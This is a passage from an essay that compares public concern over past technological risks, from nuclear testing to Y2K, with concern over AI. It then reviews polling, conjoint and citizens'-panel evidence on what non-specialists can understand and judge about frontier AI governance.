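The nuclear arms race continued after the treaty. According to Boyer, the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and both superpowers built more weapons and made them more accurate. But the share of Americans naming war as the most urgent problem fell to 16 percent by 1965. Boyer takes the 1959 and 1965 figures from different sources, so the question wording may have differed and the size of the drop is approximate. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

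One popular explanation for the decline in public concern about nuclear weapons was what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called "psychic numbing", the idea that people deaden their feelings about a threat too large to face. Another was that the military and its contractors had shaped public opinion. Boyer finds both incomplete because human psychology and the contractors' interests were the same in 1959 as in 1965, so neither explains why concern fell when it did.

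He offers several reasons that do fit the timing. Treaties gave an impression of progress, and better relations between the superpowers may really have made war less likely. Testing moved underground, where nobody could photograph it and it no longer contaminated milk. Publicity for nuclear power made people view atomic energy more favorably. Nuclear strategy became a technical specialty, and the theory that nobody will attack a country certain to strike back, known as deterrence, suggested that the weapons would never have to be used.

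The Vietnam War took most of the remaining attention, including that of many activists. In July 1966, SANE's board reached nuclear disarmament at item nine of a long agenda otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems facing the country, and 63 percent mentioned Vietnam, while 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

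Downs thought people lose interest in a problem once they see what they would have to give up to solve it. In the nuclear case, many seem to have lost interest because the test ban, a partial solution, had removed the part of the problem they could feel. The test-ban campaign's success probably made further progress harder.

### The freeze campaign and *The Day After*

Nuclear weapons became a mass concern again around 1980. President Reagan increased military spending, talks with the Soviet Union stalled, and a Defense Department official suggested that people could survive an attack in ditches covered with doors and dirt. Campaigners asked for a "freeze", in which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported the idea in polls, although as many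 doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to it. That June, hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York.

Most supporters did nothing beyond stating their support. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. Typical Americans expected to die if a nuclear war happened, but they seldom worried about it and did not write letters, join groups or give money. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying from it and goes on with normal life. One-third was the average estimate of the chance of nuclear war within a lifetime in a Pittsburgh survey; a Chicago sample put it at one-half. The few activists differed mainly in that they thought about nuclear war often, meaning several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could help prevent it.

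On November 20, 1983, the ABC television network showed *The Day After*, a drama about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Estimates of the audience range from over 80 million to about 100 million. An ABC executive had the idea after watching *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Groups campaigning for a nuclear freeze obtained advance copies, organized viewing parties and sent out discussion kits. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one campaigner told the *New York Times*. Supporters of nuclear deterrence also expected the film to help the freeze campaign, and they dreaded it. Because both sides made such definite predictions, many researchers were ready to measure the film's effects.

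The film *The Day After* did not change minds about policy. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, describes a national telephone survey of 510 people just before the broadcast and 418 just after it that evening. Support for a nuclear freeze and opinions about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be did not change. The only change favored Reagan, as the share of people who declined to say whether he or the Democrat Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 to 58 percent. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Fiske cites more than a dozen papers that found no effect on policy preferences, with samples ranging from classrooms to the whole country. Support for the freeze had little room to grow, since more than three-quarters of Americans already favored it, and the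 film did not discuss policy.

After the film aired, both viewers and non-viewers reported spending more time thinking about nuclear war, which suggests that the publicity mattered more than the broadcast. The effect faded after several weeks. In *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Viewing made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern, but it did not raise the importance they gave nuclear war relative to inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad.

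Researchers disagree about some of the film's other effects. Fiske concluded that it had essentially no impact on how likely people thought a nuclear war was, or on whether they thought they could do anything about it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found changes in both. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward, when people felt less able to influence events and less eager to survive a war, but more inclined to take part in antinuclear activities.

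The timing of the surveys may explain part of the disagreement. Weeks of publicity had reached the people Adams's team interviewed by the evening of the broadcast, so a comparison within that evening could detect only the effect of the film. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier, so their results could also reflect the publicity, along with any other events between their first survey and the period soon after the broadcast. Within days of the broadcast, the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

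Fears of mass distress were exaggerated. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), based on a survey of parents the night after the broadcast, found that older children were more upset than younger ones but that the film was not very upsetting overall. Hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. ABC reported about 1,000 calls to its switchboards, or roughly one for every 80,000 viewers by the lower audience estimate. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

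Mental Floss reports that Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and the deployment of missiles in Europe continued. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to abolish those missiles and others like them. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, and nobody can say how much the marches or the film contributed to the agreement.

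### Pesticides and gene splicing

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and popular writer, published *Silent Spring* in 1962. The book argued that DDT and other pesticides were killing birds and fish and building up in human bodies. The *New Yorker* printed long extracts that June. In July newspapers reported how narrowly the United States had avoided the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, so readers were already thinking about chemicals that experts had called safe. Carson also drew on public fear of nuclear fallout, comparing pesticides with radiation and mentioning strontium-90 early in the book. Chemical companies attacked her, which drew more news coverage, and in 1963 CBS broadcast a documentary about the dispute.

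Good polling on pesticides from those years is hard to find. The nearest measure is a broader Gallup question, which asked Americans to choose from a list the three problems that most needed the government's attention. Air and water pollution was chosen by 17 percent in 1965 and 53 percent in 1970. Carson deserves only part of the credit for this increase, because those years also brought an oil spill, visible smog and Earth Day. The government created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Farmers could use other pesticides, so the ban cost much less than most environmental reforms and gave people little reason to tire of it.

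Scientists working with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, raised the alarm about it themselves. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments, partly because they feared that bacteria carrying cancer-causing genes might escape from a laboratory. Researchers generally complied. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety rules, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

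Harvard University was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments that federal guidelines permitted. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, opposed the plan. A local newspaper reported the dispute, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. The city council asked for a pause and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. Its members included a nun who worked at a hospital and the owner of a heating-oil business. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the city passed an ordinance along those lines.

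The national public was never very involved. In a 1979 survey for the National Science Foundation, about two-thirds of American adults said scientists should not do research that could create new forms of life, but few had done anything about it. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none. No accident happened, the first useful products appeared, and the health institutes relaxed their rules. This looks like Downs's cycle except at the end, when interest declined mainly because the danger came to seem smaller. The cost of dealing with the danger had little to do with the decline.

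### Genetically modified food on two continents

European and American shops began selling genetically modified (GM) food within a few years of each other, but the two publics reacted very differently. The crops were mostly the same, so something else must have caused the difference.

Europeans did not reject genetically modified (GM) food at first. Two British supermarkets began selling a clearly labeled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it sold well. That March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Unlabeled GM soybeans arrived from America that autumn. Greenpeace and other campaigners protested, Prince Charles wrote against GM crops in 1998, and in early 1999 British newspapers ran many stories about "Frankenstein foods". Supermarkets withdrew GM products. The European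 Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004 and introduced strict labeling rules. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 70 percent of people in the EU agreed that GM food was fundamentally unnatural.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that genetically modified (GM) foods generally needed no special label. By 2006, most of the country's soybeans and corn were GM varieties, and much processed food contained oil, starch or syrup made from them. Yet in a poll that year for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only 26 percent of Americans thought they had ever eaten GM food, and 60 percent thought they had not. Americans had no more direct experience of harm than Europeans did, and they had neither a beef scandal nor labels to make them wonder about their food. A federal labeling requirement took effect only in 2022.

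Nisbet (2006), writing about 25 years of media coverage of the plant biotechnology debate, proposed that attention depends partly on the kind of institution where a dispute takes place, how hard interested groups lobby the media, and what other issues are competing for space. A decision inside a regulatory agency, for example, gives reporters much less to write about than an argument between governments and supermarkets. These factors usefully add to Downs's account, which dealt mainly with the problem and its audience.

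### Climate change

Scientists had warned about carbon dioxide for decades before the summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had already begun. The country was in a drought and a heat wave, and the testimony made front pages. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 39 percent in 1986 to 58 percent in 1988. Governments set up an international scientific panel that year and signed a framework treaty in 1992. In 1997 they agreed on the first binding emission limits for rich countries, which the United States never ratified.

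Since then concern has risen and fallen several times. In Gallup polls, 26 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2004, 41 percent in 2007, 25 percent in 2011 and 45 percent in 2017. Former vice president Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, shortly before the 2007 high, and the financial crisis of 2008 came before the 2011 low, though neither was necessarily the cause. Many people who worry about global warming still rank other issues higher.

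Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and columnist, saw media attention to the environment as a whole rise and fall twice. By her account, the excitement after the first Earth Day lasted almost ten years, which suggests Downs was right to expect a long cycle. The repeated waves in climate opinion are harder to fit into his model. He allowed for occasional revivals after an issue's decline, but a revival that exceeds the original peak looks more like a new cycle, and a model that allows both long declines and large recoveries does not rule out much.

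### Nanotechnology and the year 2000 problem

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, seemed for a few years likely to cause a public scare. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, an outcome that became known as "gray goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Michael Crichton published a thriller about swarms of such machines in 2002. A Canadian campaign group demanded a moratorium. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a long report on the subject in 2004, but they were much more concerned about inhaled particles than about gray goo.

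The public hardly noticed nanotechnology. A survey for that report found that 29 percent of British adults had heard of it and 19 percent could offer any definition. In a 2008 American poll, nearly half of adults had heard nothing about it. A possible trigger for concern came in 2006, when about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found no nanoparticles in it and attention faded. Governments acted without public pressure. The US Congress funded research on the technology's social effects from 2003, and the EU later required labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics. Experts, a frightening story, a best-selling novelist and an organized campaign were evidently not enough to make nanotechnology a public concern.

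The year 2000 problem drew wide public attention, although it was not dramatic. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, they might treat the year as 1900. Programmers had known this for a long time. A 1993 article in *Computerworld* helped to publicize the problem, and consultants, insurers, banks and governments spread the warning. The US government appointed a coordinator in 1998, and Congress passed laws that encouraged companies to share information and limited lawsuits. The Department of Commerce later estimated that the country had spent about $100 billion on repairs and preparation.

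In mid-1998, about half of Americans told Gallup they expected major problems from the Y2K computer bug. By the last weeks of 1999, fewer than one in ten did. Worry fell as companies and agencies reported that they had fixed their systems, even though news coverage kept growing until New Year's Eve. Little went wrong, and public attention ended within weeks. The fixed date had made it easy to get money and attention for the problem, but once it passed, people had no reason to stay interested. They still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been small, since some countries that had spent little also had few failures.

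### How AI compares

| Case | Trigger | Main carriers | Dated measure | Policy that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Fallout from 1954 onward | Scientists, SANE, writers, civil defense officials | 64% of Americans named war as the most urgent problem, 1959 | Partial test ban, 1963 |
| Nuclear freeze | Arms buildup and tension, about 1980 | Campaigners, churches, doctors, television | About 80% of Americans backed a freeze, 1982 | No freeze; treaty on some missiles, 1987 |
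| Pesticides | *Silent Spring*, 1962 | A writer, magazines, television | 53% of Americans chose pollution as a top-three problem, 1970 | Environmental agency, 1970; DDT ban, 1972 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' letter, 1974 | The researchers themselves, then a city council | About two-thirds of Americans opposed creating new life forms, 1979 | Federal guidelines, 1976; Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
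| GM food | Beef scandal and soybean imports, 1996 | Campaigners and newspapers in Europe | 70% in the EU called it unnatural, 2010; 26% of Americans thought they had eaten it, 2006 | EU halt on approvals, 1998 to 2004; few US rules |
| Climate change | Senate testimony and drought, 1988 | Scientists, politicians, film-makers | 58% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, 1988 | Treaties from 1992 |
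| Nanotechnology | None that lasted | Experts, a novelist, a campaign group | 29% of British adults had heard of it, 2004 | Research funding, some labels |
| Year 2000 problem | A fixed date | Programmers, consultants, governments | About half of Americans expected major problems, 1998 | Repairs and two US laws |

The warnings about advanced AI began much as those about recombinant DNA did, the closest match among earlier technologies, with people doing the work telling the public it might be dangerous. But Berg's colleagues were academics who depended largely on the same few funders and could stop for a year without losing much, whereas AI companies have investors and competitors. The Cambridge board was also dealing with a local hazard, because the risky experiments would take place in a particular building in the city, while a town that votes on a data center does not decide which models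 a company builds.

AI resembles nuclear weapons in the scale of the possible harm and in how much of the debate takes place among specialists. But AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and nothing like the strontium-90 found in milk, which made an abstract danger personal for families. The AI harms that people experience directly, such as lost work, may keep the subject in the news without making loss of control over AI seem any closer. AI also has no agreed deadline, because forecasters give different dates for transformative AI, and if one of those dates passes quietly, nobody will know whether the danger has passed too.

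Chatbots are visible to their users, unlike GM food in America, and have a well-known name, unlike nanotechnology. Their everyday usefulness may calm fears of more advanced systems, much as enthusiasm for nuclear power once made the bomb seem less threatening. AI partly meets Downs's conditions. So far only a minority of people seem to have suffered serious harm from it, and the arrangements that produce it benefit powerful companies and a very large number of users. But it has not become dull, because companies keep releasing systems with new abilities. Of the older technologies, perhaps only nuclear weapons, with their test explosions, supplied news so regularly. If Downs is right about boredom, the public should lose interest when the releases begin to feel routine.

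The lull in public attention after the 1963 nuclear test ban suggests that attention can also fade once a law addresses the most visible harms. A law on visible AI harms, such as cloned voices or chatbots that endanger children, could satisfy much of the public while leaving questions about frontier AI unresolved. This is an inference from one case, and the test ban came during a general improvement in relations between the superpowers that has no obvious counterpart in AI.

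The eight cases in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Some influenced others. For example, Carson drew on fears of fallout, and a film about a power plant led to a film about nuclear war. Most are American, where polling started early. Above all, they are cases people remember, which favors technologies that became famous. Nanotechnology is included because specialists still discuss why it did not become a public concern, but many other warnings must have received even less attention. To estimate how often expert alarm turns into public concern, a researcher would have to start with the warnings and track what followed. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment published about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, and a random sample of their subjects would be a better starting point than a list of well-known scares.

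## What non-specialists can understand and judge about frontier AI

Residents with no background in gene splicing were able to review it for the city of Cambridge, but their question was fairly narrow. Frontier AI raises a wider mix of questions. Non-specialists can judge some of them about as well as engineers can, but on others they have to rely on someone else's judgment.

### Four kinds of question

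Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company wants to sell access to the public. Hospitals and water companies run a lot of old software with undiscovered flaws. Their staff could use the model to find and repair these flaws, but criminals could also use it to break in.

*What can the model do?* To find out, security engineers would have it try to break into copies of real hospital systems and record how often it succeeded, how long it took and how much human help it needed. Running these tests requires access to the model, which the company controls until it starts selling it, and interpreting the results requires training in computer security. Marta, the school-bus driver in Ohio, has neither, but she can ask who ran the tests and whether the testers were free to publish a bad result.

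Predicting what will happen next means estimating how many criminals will use the model, how quickly hospitals will repair their systems and how much better next year's model will be. Specialists know the past trends, so their estimates should be better than Marta's. But knowing how a model works is of limited help in predicting what criminals and hospital managers will do.

*How much risk is acceptable, and for what gain?* The company could release the model now, or first give hospitals six months of private access. Waiting would protect patients, but it would keep a useful tool from every business outside the arrangement, and a rival might release something similar anyway. The choice depends on estimates of what the model can do and what will happen next, and on how bad it would be for Marta and other patients if an emergency room shut down for a week. Engineering training gives no one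 special authority on how bad that would be.

*Who should decide?* The company, a federal agency, Congress or an international body could make the decision. To choose among them, it helps to know who bears the consequences if the decision is wrong, who has staff able to interpret the test results, and whom voters can remove. Some of this is specialist knowledge about institutions, but most adults have dealt with companies and government offices, so they have some basis for a view.

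In practice, it is hard to separate questions about what a model can do from questions about how much risk to accept. An engineer who reports that a model "cannot" break into a hospital's network may mean that it succeeded once in 200 attempts, and treating that rate as a failure is a judgment about risk. A citizen who would accept a 1 percent chance of a serious attack has to rely on someone else to estimate the actual chance.

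Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, similarly argues that an assembly of ordinary citizens is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterward whether institutions behaved legitimately. Xiyue considers it badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes information too dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that citizens set limits in advance. In the hospital example, an assembly might decide under what conditions officials could order the company to switch the model off, while engineers would work out how it got in.

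### Whether citizens can judge at all

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the best-known case against expecting much of the public. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to see. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he added that democratic theory expected citizens to have informed opinions on everything, which he could not manage himself even though he followed public affairs for a living. He wanted to leave policy to the insiders who dealt with it. Outsiders would step in when the insiders quarreled and choose a side by outward signs, such as whether a party accepted rules and open inquiry. On that view, non-specialists should not set release dates for AI models, but they could reasonably turn against a company that refuses to let anyone else test its models.

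Philip Converse's finding that many Americans answered policy questions almost at random gave Lippmann's view some statistical support. Later researchers showed how readily people give opinions when asked. In a 1980 study by George Bishop and colleagues, about a third of respondents in the Cincinnati area took a position on repealing a fictitious law, the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975.

AI policy is likely to draw such answers because many people have never thought about it before a pollster asks. Many will admit this if the questionnaire lets them. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, includes a 2025 survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. When asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31 percent chose the Swiss government, the most common answer, followed by 27 percent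 who said they did not know.

In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen replied to Converse that vague questions explained most of the instability in people's answers. Someone with a steady but moderate view may agree with a loosely worded statement one year and disagree with it two years later. If Achen was right, part of what looks like public confusion about AI comes from vague poll questions.

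The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's description but rejected his conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he compared government to shoemaking. The shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix a shoe, but the person wearing it knows that it pinches and where. Dewey thought that experts who lose touch with everyone else become a class with interests of their own. He asked citizens only to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns, not to carry out technical investigations themselves. He thought they could do this much better if public debate improved.

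Dewey's argument works well for harms that people already experience, such as losing money to a cloned voice. It works less well for loss of control over AI systems, which nobody has experienced yet. On that risk, citizens can mostly help decide what risks to accept and whom to trust, and even those judgments depend on other people's estimates.

### Endorsements as shortcuts

Citizens may not need to know much if they can find somebody reliable to follow. In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival proposals to reform insurance. The proposals were long and technical, and insurers, lawyers and consumer groups spent tens of millions of dollars on contradictory advertising. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Some knew the details of the proposals, others knew few details but knew which proposals the insurance industry supported,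 and a third group knew neither.

Lupia reported in 1994 that voters who knew only the insurance industry's position voted much as well-informed voters did, while those who knew neither that position nor the details of the proposals voted differently. A voter who wanted lower premiums could do fairly well by assuming that whatever insurers supported was probably bad for her. This result is encouraging for anyone worried about rational ignorance, since learning who supports a proposal takes much less time than reading it. The study could not show whether the well-informed voters were right about what the proposals would do.

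Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later set out when it makes sense to follow someone else's advice. The listener has to believe that the adviser knows the subject and wants roughly what the listener wants. If their interests differ, something else must keep the adviser honest, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance of being caught.

AI policy often fails these tests. The insurers had a fairly clear common interest in 1988, but AI companies and investors have funded both sides of the debate over regulation, so the industry has no single position. Experts also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears.

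Voters who decide to trust experts on AI risk still have to choose which experts, because their estimates differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given far higher figures than most of their colleagues.

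A harder problem is that companies hold many of the key facts. Before the hacking model is released, its developer knows the most about it and has the most to gain from a favorable verdict. A university researcher may have no financial stake but may never have used it. Laws that open models to outside testers or punish false safety reports would therefore give even people who never read a report more reason to believe what insiders tell them. People already discount what companies say, but they can't tell from distrust alone whether a particular model is dangerous. In the Swiss survey, 57 percent had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies and barely 2 percent for social media companies.

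### What people know about AI

Many people use AI without feeling that they understand it. In the Swiss survey, 87 percent had used at least one AI tool in the previous year, but only 47 percent called themselves rather or very familiar with AI. Knowledge tests are better evidence of understanding than self-ratings, though they mostly cover everyday products.

In December 2022, Pew asked about 11,000 American adults six questions about where they might encounter AI, for example in product recommendations or email spam filters. Thirty percent got all six right. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked what a system like ChatGPT does when someone gives it a question. Only 28 percent chose the correct answer, that it predicts words from learned patterns. Forty-five percent thought it looked up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it followed a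 script of prewritten responses. These mistakes could matter for policy. For example, someone who imagines a database will probably think that the company chose each answer and can fix a bad one by correcting an entry.

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues tested people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023, before a weekend of discussion about chatbots (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). Among the Americans, 34 percent knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents false information as true, and about 20 percent knew what kind of data developers use to train large language models. The Spanish figures were 29 and 13 percent. These people had volunteered to spend a weekend talking about AI, so the general public might have scored lower.

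None of these questions is about frontier AI. A person can define a hallucination without knowing whether developers can predict what a new model will do, or whether any official has to approve it before release. Facts about law and institutions would probably be more useful to a voter than facts about training data. It is also unclear how knowing more would affect people's opinions. In a seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked three factual questions about face recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic. People who answered all three correctly supported regulation more than the rest did, even after allowing for age, education and income. Knowledge may have made them more cautious, or people who were already cautious may read more about AI.

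### How far wording moves the answers

If opinions on AI are weakly held, small changes in a question should change the answers. Markus Langer and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two experiments, involving 397 and 622 people. They described automated decision systems to different participants under different names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Polls about "AI" and "computer programs that make decisions" may therefore produce different results about the same system.

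The wording of a question also affects specialists' answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the dates should have been close. The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Sensitivity to wording is therefore poor evidence that only the public is confused. It may show that nobody has a settled answer to questions about the future of AI.

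Many of the groups that pay for political polls about AI want a particular law, which gives them a motive to slant the questions. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, drew criticism for its polls on SB 1047, the vetoed California AI safety bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a poll whose wording the institute's director agreed on with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of regulating AI. The questions included arguments from both sides, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1. This is good evidence that one-sided wording was not the only reason earlier polls found a majority in favor. The poll does not measure how many percentage points the wording changed the result, since that would require giving the old and new questions to random halves of the same sample.

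### Choosing between whole policies

In most polls, respondents can favor safety in one question and innovation in the next without having to choose between them. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this with a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to find out which product features matter to buyers. In December 2025 they showed pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

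Each proposal had three features. Its purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and the rules would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer assigned the features at random. One pair might have looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety | Innovation |
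| Who develops the rules | Technology firms | Governments |
| Where they apply | Nationally | Internationally |

Someone who wants safety, government rules and international rules cannot have all three here. If she picks Proposal 1, she gives up two of them for the one she likes more. Each person made nine such choices, on AI at work, in policing and in war. Because the researchers combined the features at random, they could work out how much each one raised or lowered a proposal's appeal.

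Safety mattered most to respondents, who across all pairs chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. The 12-point figure includes the roughly 43 percent of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. Simple arithmetic suggests that the safety proposal won about 60 percent of the pairs in which purpose differed, and the government proposal won about 53 percent of those in which the rule-maker differed. On these figures, Proposal 1 would narrowly beat Proposal 2, with about 55 percent.

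A clear majority of choices favored safety, but two in five did not. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries favored international rules. Left-right ideology made no difference to which designs people chose, perhaps because few parties had yet taken a firm side for voters to follow.

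Respondents in the experiment chose the proposal on the left 55.8 percent of the time, whatever it contained, so position seems to have mattered more than whether governments or companies would make the rules. Random assignment kept this bias from distorting the averages, but the bias suggests that many individual choices were not very firm. About four in ten respondents also failed a demanding attention check, although the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left them out. The preference for government rules was 3 to 4 points stronger in the later rounds than in the first, perhaps because some people were working out what they thought as they went along.

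A more serious limit is that the proposals did not specify what people would have to give up. "Safety against AI harms" appeals to almost anyone, and nobody had to accept a delayed cancer drug or a lower wage to get it. The experiment does show which broad aim people put first when they cannot have both. But it provides little evidence of how much risk they would accept for a given gain, which is the judgment needed in the hospital example.

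### Panels that hear evidence first

Survey respondents usually answer with little preparation. Deliberative panels show what citizens might think after hearing evidence and discussing it together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the version that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers poll a representative sample before and after participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question competing experts. Earlier panels on other subjects often changed average opinion substantially.

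The largest such exercise on chatbots took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid for it, Stanford ran it, and Chang and colleagues reported the results. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in the four countries. About a third said they were interested, and 1,545 took part online, or 9.4 percent of those interviewed. Another 1,108 people formed a control group that answered both surveys without discussion. The participants met in small groups on video calls moderated by software and considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* gives the number of groups as 166.

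The share of participants who knew what a hallucination is rose from 40 to 60 percent in Germany and from 34 to 50 percent in the United States, but only from 25 to 33 percent in Brazil. Brazilian participants did slightly worse afterward when asked how chatbots work. Only participants were tested, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice.

Participants' opinions changed less than their knowledge. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each country, to 54 percent in the United States and 82 percent in Brazil. Awareness that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Views on many proposals barely changed. For example, 53 percent of Americans at first opposed letting people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person, and 55 percent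 did afterward. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that it is also useful to know which opinions stay the same after a weekend of counterarguments.

Stanford's later forums covered AI agents and legislation. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve the final step. Participants could judge which risks were acceptable without knowing how an agent works inside. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated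 decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing.

The Swiss assembly was smaller and slower. The EPFL AI Center wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to take part for four days. A weighted lottery picked 40 of them, partly correcting the imbalance among the volunteers. They met over two weekends in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for human-made work and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. On average, they felt more favorable toward AI at the end, although there was no control group.

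During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, the Belgian government held a panel of 60 residents, chosen by lot, who met over three weekends. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 randomly selected people to a series of public events during the week of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The participants called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. A group of 11 can produce thoughtful recommendations, but it is too small to show what share of the public would agree with them.

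An earlier British exercise gives better evidence of what non-specialists can judge. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute asked two five-day citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, when an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. The jurors mostly put accuracy first in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, and explanation first in hiring and criminal justice. They didn't need to know how to code to see that a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant wants to know what to challenge.

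Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* did not meet, although the project is often grouped with these panels. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals online. The project excluded the people who knew least, those who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024).

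Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their patterns of opinion. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just short of the effective cutoff of 0.723. This method favors statements that both groups like and keeps a large group from outvoting a small one.

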